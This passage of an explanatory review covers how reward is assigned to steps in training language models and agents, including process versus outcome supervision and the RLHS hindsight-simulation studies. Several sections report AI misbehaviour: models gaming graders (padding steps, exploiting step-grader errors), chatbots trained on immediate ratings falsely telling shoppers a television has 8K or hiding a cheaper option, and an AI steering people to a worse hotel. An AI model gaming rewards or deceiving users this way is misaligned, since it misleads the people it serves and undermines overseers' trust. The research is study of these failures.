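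The researchers compared this with GRPO, a common method that trains a model by comparing whole runs. They tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 500 software problems that it hadn't trained on. It solved 44.2% before training, 49.2% after 20 updates on its own reviews, and 48.0% after 40 updates with GRPO. The two methods differ by only six problems, which could easily be chance. Training on reviews took about half as long for the same number of updates.

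To see which actions each method encouraged, Light and colleagues had another model, GPT-6 Astra, label each turn in a set of recorded runs as correct or incorrect. They then checked which turns became more probable after ten updates:

| Training method | Correct turns that became more probable | Incorrect turns that became more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Own reviews | 32% | 21% |
| GRPO | 44% | 45% |

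GRPO hardly distinguished good turns from bad ones, as expected when every step in a run shares the same score. Training on reviews did distinguish them, even though the reviews were never used as direct instructions for any turn. However, a single model judged which turns were good or bad, and Light and colleagues can only suggest why learning to explain a run changes how the trained model acts.

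Reviews also helped where GRPO had nothing to compare. On two individual tasks, the original model had failed all 64 attempts. After 40 updates on reviews of its failures, it solved one task in 1.75% of attempts and the other in 3.29%.

The default reviews included the final test verdict. When Light and colleagues withheld it, the trained model solved 246 of the 500 problems, the same number as with the verdict. They suggest that the record already contained enough evidence, including the results of tests the agent had run itself. In the running example, an agent could learn from the failed tests at step 19 without the developer's thumbs-down, but it would have much less to learn from if it had skipped the tests. The researchers still used verdicts to choose the training tasks, keeping only those that the original model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

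The effect of a review also depends on the question the model considers. In another version, the model considered how it could have finished successful tasks more directly. Around the tenth update, it used 13% fewer turns but solved 58.4% of its training attempts instead of 61.6%.

A review can also change the score for a whole run without locating the mistake. In *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent estimates after each run how much of the task it completed, from 0 to 1. If this estimate is higher than its best average success rate so far on that task, the agent gets the difference as a bonus. For example, a shopping agent that finds the right product but fails to buy it might estimate 0.6. If its best average success rate is 0.25, it gets a bonus of 0.35. Once that rate reaches 0.6, the same failure gets no bonus.

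The agent also writes lessons that it can look up in later runs. In one version, it learns whether the run succeeded and sees an earlier run with the opposite result before writing its review. In the other, it predicts whether the run succeeded, and training rewards correct predictions. On a simulated shopping site, the first version succeeded 78.9% of the time and the second 82.3%, compared with 66.9% for GRPO. But RetroAgent spreads the bonus evenly over every step, so the agent could learn which step went wrong only from the written lessons.

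### Dividing a conversation's rating among its turns

In a conversation, the other person's reactions can help divide a rating given at the end among the individual remarks. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) used 1,656 recorded video calls between people, averaging 31 minutes. After each call, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall. The researchers trained a reward model to score each remark so that the scores added up to this rating. They also trained it to predict whether the listener's face looked positive in response, with a target of 1 for a positive expression and 0 for any other.

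Suppose a short conversation with four remarks has a rating of 2, and the listener looked pleased after the first and third. Scores of 0.5 for every remark add up to 2, but so do scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Both sets match the rating, but the second fits the listener's expressions better. The reward model needs video of the listener only during training, and can later score a remark from the text alone.

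The researchers then used different versions of the reward model to train the language model Llama 2. Crowd workers read replies to recorded conversations and selected those that met each of eight criteria. The table shows how often they selected each model's replies for three of these criteria.

| Source of the reply | Positive | Would talk to it again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 27% | 28% | 80% |
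| Trained on the overall rating | 16% | 11% | 69% |
| Trained on facial reactions | 25% | 26% | 90% |
| Trained on both | 44% | 42% | 81% |
| The person in the recording | 16% | 17% | 85% |

Training on the overall rating alone made the model worse on all eight criteria. The reward model based on that rating gave nearly every remark a similar score, so it provided little guidance about what to say. Training on facial reactions alone improved some criteria but not others. Training on both signals made the model better than the original on seven criteria and left it about as sensible.

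On a second set of conversations, written by another language model, the share of workers who would talk to the model again rose only from 66% to 70%. Lee and colleagues trained each version once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The workers also preferred the original Llama 2 to the real person on most criteria. They were judging single written replies, and a reply such as "uh huh" may work well in a video call but look poor on the page.

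## Does judging each step teach something different from judging the result?

When a rating covers a whole run or conversation, the training program has to estimate which steps led to it. That estimate is unnecessary if people grade each step, which researchers call process supervision. Outcome supervision means grading only the final result. Most comparisons of the two use mathematics problems, because a program can check the answer and a person can check the working.

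*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two rewards in this way:

$$R_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here T is the number of steps and r_t is the grade for step t, given the problem and the steps so far. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12. The answer is right, so the outcome reward is 1. If a sound step earns 1 and a faulty one 0, the process reward is 1 out of a possible 2.

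Developers can train a model to predict either kind of grade. In Uesato and colleagues' version, an outcome reward model estimates after each step how likely the solution is to reach the right answer, while a process reward model estimates how likely it is that all the steps so far are correct. For the mask problem, a good outcome reward model would score the second step high, and a good process reward model would score it low.

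Process supervision means judging each step of a solution, whether during the work or afterwards. The best-known step labels are the 800,000 collected at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). About 95% of them came from people who graded solutions a model had already finished and who could see the correct final answer. In a short early phase, people instead chose among possible next steps while the solution was still being written, but this was slow and produced repetitive labels. Uesato and colleagues' graders also judged finished solutions, and they saw a reference solution as well as the answer.

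### The first two experiments

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For outcome supervision, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate complete solutions that people had written. They then counted wrong answers and had people look for faulty steps in solutions with right answers.

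| Training | How the final solution was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then an outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
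| Imitation, then a process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome supervision, which trains only on final answers, produced about as many wrong answers as imitation of written solutions, although its labels were one to four tokens per problem and the solutions were hundreds. Outcome supervision left more faulty reasoning, but the size of the gap is uncertain because graders often disagreed. The rate of faulty reasoning was 7.9% for outcome supervision and 4.8% for imitation when counting only faults that both graders saw, and 31.7% and 18.0% when counting faults that either saw.

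The first two rows also compare more than grades, because imitation shows the model what to write. The last two rows come closer to comparing grades alone, and there the difference almost disappears. One reason may be that the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model and was then trained on only 1,560 graded solutions. Another is that the outcome reward model had partly learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect recognising a bad step was easier for it than working out the answer.

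Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (from the MATH collection) and far more step labels. People graded each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The process reward model learned to predict these grades, and its score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution whose four steps score 0.99, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.30 gets 0.27. One whose four steps all score 0.90 gets 0.66 and ranks higher, because it has no step that is probably wrong.

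For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked one. The process reward model's picks were right 78.2% of the time, well above the outcome reward model's rate. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

The two reward models were trained on different data, though. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the process model had human grades, mostly for incorrect solutions that the version in use at the time had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the large process reward model replaced human graders and labelled the same solutions in several ways. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Outcome labels worked better when the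 large model marked a solution correct only if every step was sound than when a program checked only the final answer. Some of the weakness of outcome labels therefore came from counting solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty steps.

Lightman and colleagues think scale explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between step and outcome labelling. In Lightman's results too, a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling.

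In their experiment, however, the reward model only chose among solutions that GPT-4 had already produced. It did not train GPT-4, which stayed the same from one problem to the next. When a reward model is used to train a policy, the policy changes to raise its score and can learn to exploit any mistake in the grading. Choosing from many solutions carries a milder form of this risk. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored highly. The process reward model did not get worse on those problems, but it did give high scores to other wrong solutions, including one with a subtle error in counting the ways to swap coloured balls.

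### Why outcome rewards took over

Despite Lightman and colleagues' result, developers came to train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. A program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on code with very little computation, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes such rewards as common in the training of advanced models. Step labels, by contrast, require either expert graders or a lot of computation to replay each step many times.

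A learned step grader also makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit during training. *VeriGate* (2026) says answer checks are hard to game when the checker is trustworthy, while process reward models are prone to bias and reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that step graders bring back a weakness that answer checks had removed.

Adding up step grades creates one such problem even if every grade is accurate. The table compares a three-step solution with one padded to ten steps, where each step scores 0.9.

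| How the grades combine | Three steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If a solution's reward is the sum of its step scores, a model earns more by writing extra steps, much as a robot earns more by repeating a rewarded loop than by reaching its goal. Lightman and colleagues used the product of the scores, which slightly favours short solutions. *Stop Summation* argues for the minimum score, which extra steps can't raise.

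Some training methods still use step grades. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes them as a supplement to answer checks, useful when the result shows little about where the reasoning failed. One method it covers rewards the quality of a model's reasoning about code only if the final program is correct.

### Does outcome data have to be harder to learn from?

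Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that having one score for a 20-step run, rather than a score for each step, can be only a modest disadvantage, even though the single score seems to contain much less information. Their method takes recorded runs with only a total score and looks for step rewards that add up to those totals, much like working out the price of each dish from many restaurant bills that list the dishes but show only the total. It then trains on these step rewards as if people had supplied them.

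For a new policy π, the error in its estimated average score is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded runs, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Recording four times as many runs halves the error. C measures how well the recorded runs cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes an action there to how often the recorded runs did.

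Suppose a run has 20 steps with two options at each, and the recorded runs chose at random. The new policy always takes the better option. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, it takes each of its actions twice as often as the recorded runs did, so C is 2. Only about one in 2²⁰ recorded runs (one in a million) followed the new policy's whole sequence. Jia and colleagues showed that learning from outcomes need only depend on C, rather than on the much larger 2²⁰ as researchers had feared.

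The proof assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward is among those the program considers, and that each situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. The recorded runs must also cover the new policy's actions. Text generation fits these conditions poorly. Each situation a language model faces includes every word so far, so two runs that differ at step 1 never reach the same situation again. In the example, C then rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their advantage disappears for text produced token by token.

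In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated exactly, apart from minor factors, how much more data is still needed when each run gets only one score. Doubling the length of the runs can multiply the number of runs needed by 16, compared with 8 when every step is scored.

They also proved that learning from recorded runs can be much harder when a task gives a reward only if every step succeeds. It may then require about 2^H runs for a task with H steps, or about a million for 20 steps. The task is like a lock with 20 switches that opens in only one setting, so a failed attempt shows only that at least one switch is wrong. Many proofs and programs are closer to this lock than to a restaurant bill, since one bad step can ruin the result. This is a worst case, though, and a model that already solves some of its training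 problems learns much more from each attempt. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found a fundamental gap between outcome and step feedback for agents that have to explore and collect their own data.

Developers who can restart a run from any step can also calculate step grades from outcomes. Jia and colleagues proved that an action's advantage is a safe grade, while its plain chance of success can teach the wrong policy. Suppose action A leads to a situation where every next action succeeds 70% of the time. Action B leads to a situation where one of four next actions always succeeds and the others always fail. For an agent that chooses at random, the chance of success is 70% after A and 25% after B, so A gets the higher grade even though the best plan is B followed by the action that always succeeds.

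| Plan | Grades if each step earns its chance of success | Grades if each step earns its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, then any action | 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.40 | 0.225 + 0 = 0.225 |
| B, then the winning action | 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25 | −0.225 + 0.75 = 0.525 |

Using plain chances of success as rewards favours A because it rewards the agent twice for being in a promising situation. Advantages reward the agent only for doing better than it would have done on average, so they favour the better plan.

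Either way, these grades measure whether a step helps to reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. The mask solution's faulty second step would get an excellent grade because it led directly to 12.

### Newer comparisons of training with each reward

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K and varied only the reward. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for overly long solutions. They checked answers on 1,319 problems and reasoning on 45.

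| Reward | Right answers | Logically valid reasoning | Difference from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |

Step rewards led to more correct answers, as expected for a weak model that rarely gets a whole solution right. But the model trained only on step rewards produced the worst reasoning, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that process supervision leads to more valid steps. It wrote long solutions with correct calculations that repeated or contradicted each other. Adding a small reward for the answer nearly tripled the share of valid solutions. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 45 problems. The reference calculations usually include the one that produces the answer, so the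 step rewards probably covered the result too.

The mixture didn't always help. A reward of 10% process and 90% outcome produced only 49.3% right answers, fewer than the outcome reward alone.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learned grader with fixed rules. The researchers first trained models to discuss chess positions in a set format, naming several candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation. A program could then extract each claim and compare it with the rules of chess or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The program gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model still got wrong most often. They ran a similar experiment on GSM8K, where the program checked the arithmetic.

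The table shows how often each model's answer was right, and how often the answer agreed with the model's own reasoning.

| Model and task | Format training only | Plus outcome reward | Plus outcome reward and checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | 21% right, 96% consistent | 53% right, 72% consistent | 54% right, 98% consistent |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | 22% right, 98% consistent | 54% right, 31% consistent | 55% right, 99% consistent |
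| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 45% right, 82% consistent | 76% right, 62% consistent | 76% right, 89% consistent |

Checking the claims hardly changed the number of right answers, but without the checks, the Llama model picked a move that contradicted its own analysis more than two-thirds of the time. The checks rewarded consistency, among other things, so some improvement in it was almost certain. How much the reasoning deteriorated when only the answer was rewarded is more informative.

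Kim and colleagues also trained a model using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade each step. Two other language models rated the resulting reasoning from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 2.2 and 2.6 for this model, and 3.4 and 3.5 for the one trained with fixed checks. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini often wrote in a hesitant, thinking-aloud style, and the researchers suspect that the grader rewarded this style as if it were careful work. The comparison is somewhat biased towards fixed checks, because the raters gave credit for concrete moves and figures, which the set format required. Fixed checks also need something like Stockfish to compare with, which most tasks lack.

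A language-model grader can still improve on checking answers alone. *PRIME* (2026) used a much larger model to check whether the reasoning supported the answer. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion. These gains are in final answers, which Kim and colleagues' checks barely affected. Whether judging the steps improves the result therefore seems to depend on the task and on how often a lucky guess earns full marks.

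*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why outcome rewards can make a model's reasoning worse. If some shortcut predicts the right answer on all the training problems and is easier to learn than real reasoning, the model will tend to learn the shortcut. Step checks prevent this if the shortcut can't produce valid steps. These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, but they do show that step checks should matter most when such a shortcut exists. More training problems of the same kind won't help in that case, because the shortcut works on those too.

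Criticising individual steps can also help a model that is not being trained. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) had one language model criticise another's solution, which the second model then revised. On three benchmarks, scores were 8.5 to 12.1 percentage points higher when the critic judged individual steps than when it judged the result. Chen ran each test once, and one baseline looks doubtful because a model that scored 26.7% alone on a set of 30 competition problems scored 88.9% by majority vote over five attempts.

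### Learning to judge steps from results alone

The outcome reward model in 2022 unexpectedly agreed with people's step labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, turned this effect into a training method. A language model reads a finished solution, reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only this final judgment. Because checking the steps makes the judgment more accurate, the model also gets better at labelling steps.

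After training on 3,200 solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first mistake in a solution. A model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, though that model was older.

Fan and colleagues also worked out when this should succeed. They measured information in bits, where one bit settles an even yes-or-no question:

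$$\text{information about the steps} \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is how much the model's written thoughts reveal about which steps are correct. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D after a first reading R, before any thinking. H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty left by the model's error rate P_e, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the model knew the correctness Y of every step.

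Suppose that after a first reading, success and failure are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and that the model's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are correct nearly determines the outcome, so the last term might be 0.1 bits. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. For an agent whose success also depends on a website or a customer, the last term might be 0.6 bits. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the thoughts contain any information about the steps.

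The results fit this. On recorded runs of agents, three models improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average at finding the first error, and one got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. All of these results are for judges. Fan and colleagues did not show that a model trained on outcomes to solve problems learns to take sounder steps, and Kim and colleagues' results with chess models suggest that it may not.

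### Faults that each kind of grading misses

Checking only the result misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that these errors are harder to catch, since anyone can discard solutions with wrong answers. Such errors in reasoning matter little when the user needs only the answer and the check is complete, but they matter a great deal to a student reading the solution to learn the method. Even sound written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, whether training rewards the steps or the result.

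Grading each step separately misses faults that only show up across steps. Palandye and colleagues' model contradicted itself but still got credit for each calculation. Early in Lightman and colleagues' labelling, when people chose one step at a time, solutions sometimes got stuck in long series of reasonable remarks that made almost no progress. To grade steps, the grader also has to understand the work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips. A program can measure a layout's size and power use, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

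Both problems can occur with the coding agent. A grader who looks only at step 7 may approve the deletion because the file seems unused, and the failed tests at step 19 would reveal the mistake. But if the file belongs to a feature that no test covers, the tests pass, and only a grader who looks for uses of the file could catch the error.

Mathematics probably makes the two kinds of supervision look more alike than they are, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expect larger differences where bad behaviour improves the measured result. For instance, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings than one that doesn't.

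## Why do people approve of answers they later regret?

People often rate an assistant's advice before they have seen the results. For example, a shopper who asks which television to buy might rate the chat before the television arrives. The rating then depends on how good they expect the television to be, and most of what they know about it may have come from the assistant. If the assistant makes the television sound better than it is, the shopper expects more and gives a higher rating. Training on such ratings makes exaggeration more likely, even though every rating is sincere.

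Liang and colleagues, whose RLHS study compared ratings from before and after a simulated purchase, see this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximise it. They distinguish it from a problem that Lang and colleagues described in 2024, in which evaluators can't see everything the assistant did. The coding agent's developer could face both problems. If the agent's closing message leaves out the failed tests, the developer won't know about them. Even with the full record, the developer would have to guess whether the tidied project will cause trouble next month.

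### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

U is the utility, or how well things are likely to turn out for the person. It depends on s, the state of the world (for example, the television's real features), and on z, the person's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they do next. The foresight value averages U using the person's own beliefs, b, while the hindsight value uses probabilities from a separate simulator, P. The assistant's words can affect what the person buys in both formulas, but they can affect the estimate of how good the purchase is only in the foresight formula.

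Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The assistant's product information doesn't list the resolution of the cheapest television, which has a 20% chance of being 8K. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the shopper leaves. If it claims that the television has 8K, the shopper becomes 95% sure that it does and buys it.

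| The assistant's answer | The shopper's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resolution is unknown | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| It has 8K | Buys the television | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |

Training on foresight value rewards the false claim, and training on hindsight value rewards the honest answer.

The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it put the chance of 8K at 40% instead of 20%, the purchase would have a hindsight value of −0.2, and training would still favor the honest answer. If it put the chance at 70%, the value would be 0.4 and training would reward the false claim. But if the designers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, the assistant can't raise the estimate through what it tells the user, so the simulator's errors don't grow as the assistant becomes more persuasive. The assistant could still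 learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates.

How much of the aftermath an evaluator needs to see depends on how long the effects last. Liang and colleagues proved that an evaluator who sees N further steps misjudges the difference between two assistants by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. An evaluator who sees only the first step could be wrong by up to 9. After 10 more steps, the largest possible error is about 3.1, and after 50 more it is about 0.05. These limits assume that people correctly value whatever they have seen, apart from random mistakes in their choices.

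### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues tested these ideas with chatbots that advise people on products, restaurants or online courses, and published the study in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a conference on language technology. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions for products or Italian food for restaurants. In every conversation, the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features, some of which were marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers also varied whether customers could see the prices and whether they wanted the cheapest suitable option.

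The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two competing businesses, made its decisions and said which service it preferred. In standard RLHF, it compared the services right after the conversations, but in RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the required resolution. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting.

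They trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, in two main ways. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has the chatbot write new answers and trains it to get higher scores from a reward model. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the chatbot directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The researchers measured true utility as in the television example, except that the score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

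| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose while true utility fell. The PPO chatbot left customers almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something that lacked the feature they needed and would have done better to leave without buying. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes correctly said that none of them did.

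PPO did significantly more damage than DPO when both used immediate ratings. That would be expected if the ratings themselves were the problem, since PPO lets the chatbot search for new answers that score well. In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while training on simulated outcomes raised true utility.

To test a weaker simulator, Liang and colleagues replaced the large model with the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. But it is much easier to predict whether a television has 8K than how a change of career will turn out, and the researchers acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations.

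### The test with real customers

All the feedback in training came from a language model, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each person had one of ten shopping tasks, with a requirement such as 8K resolution. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on simulated outcomes. They could ask about the feature or the price, and the chatbot answered with replies generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

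| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings showed no meaningful difference between the chatbots. After learning the outcome, people lowered their rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings by more than a point but hardly changed their rating of the one trained on simulated outcomes. First ratings of the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes also correlated with how well people had done (p = 0.0005). The correlation was not significant for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47), so a high first rating of that chatbot was not evidence of a good purchase.

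The experiment is stronger evidence that immediate ratings can miss deception than that deception pleases people. Simulated customers were much more satisfied with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but real customers were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots. Liang and colleagues didn't include the untrained model in this experiment, so it isn't clear whether training on immediate ratings made real customers any happier, even briefly.

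Training also affected the chatbots' behavior outside shopping conversations. Liang and colleagues ran several standard tests of truthfulness and privacy on chatbots trained only on shopping conversations.

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B | Immediate ratings | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented facts in answers (HaluEval) | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Spotting invented facts in summaries (HaluEval) | 58% | 51% | 60% |
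| Avoiding invented facts, average of four tasks (TrustLLM) | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| Refusing to reveal private email addresses (TrustLLM) | 62% | 58% | 71% |

The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. On HaluEval, which uses yes-or-no questions, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did about as well as guessing. The changes are mostly modest, but even feedback about televisions and dishwashers affected how a model handled private email addresses.

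### What the customer never finds out

Hindsight corrects an expectation only if the outcome shows whether it was right. In most of these experiments, customers learned about the product they had bought but not about the others, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One such dishwasher cost $950 and another $770, but the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so the outcome didn't reveal that the chatbot had hidden a cheaper one. The researchers also tried "oracle" hindsight, which gives customers full information about every option. This is possible in a simulated shop, but people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

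In the experiment with people, participants who bought nothing got no new information before rating the chatbot again, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would have kept its rating. Participants also spent imaginary money on products they had been told to want, and they gave the second rating within minutes of the first. The second rating therefore measured their reaction to news about a product, not their experience of owning one.

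The evidence for the simulated judge is also limited. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with those of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority every time. But a judge that disagreed with the majority in a quarter of all cases would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time. The chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may respond differently to the same ratings. Knowing the outcome can also bias a judge, for instance by making a sensible recommendation look bad after bad luck. A safety method called MONA deliberately relies on foresight instead.

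The shop also gave the assistant unusual power, because it was the customer's only source of information. Results from other experiments differ on how far assistants can change what people do. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI steered people towards a more expensive, lower-rated hotel. Half of those who received no warning chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw warnings during the conversation. None of the warnings made people better at flagging manipulation, and a version that also made them stop and think did not significantly reduce how many chose the hotel. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with an AI, with another person or with nobody. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but also more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Donations did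 not differ between the three groups. People may like an adviser's answers without following them, especially when they can judge the matter for themselves.

### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern among users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used other Claude models to rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks:

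- **Distorted beliefs:** the assistant confirms a false or unsupported belief, such as a user's theory that relatives and government agencies are following them.
- **Distorted value judgements:** the assistant decides moral questions for the user, for example by declaring a partner "toxic".
- **Distorted actions:** the assistant takes over personal decisions, for example by writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

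The classifier generally measured the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely shows what a user really values or does afterwards. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The paper reports a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts the rate at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The paper also reports signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they regretted acting on the assistant's guidance in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

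To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to 563,612 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive, so chat users, like the people who trained robots, praised far more often than they criticized. The table compares each group with this average.

| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
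|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | More approval than average | More approval than average |
| Value judgements | More approval than average | Less approval than average |
| Actions | More approval than average | Less approval than average |

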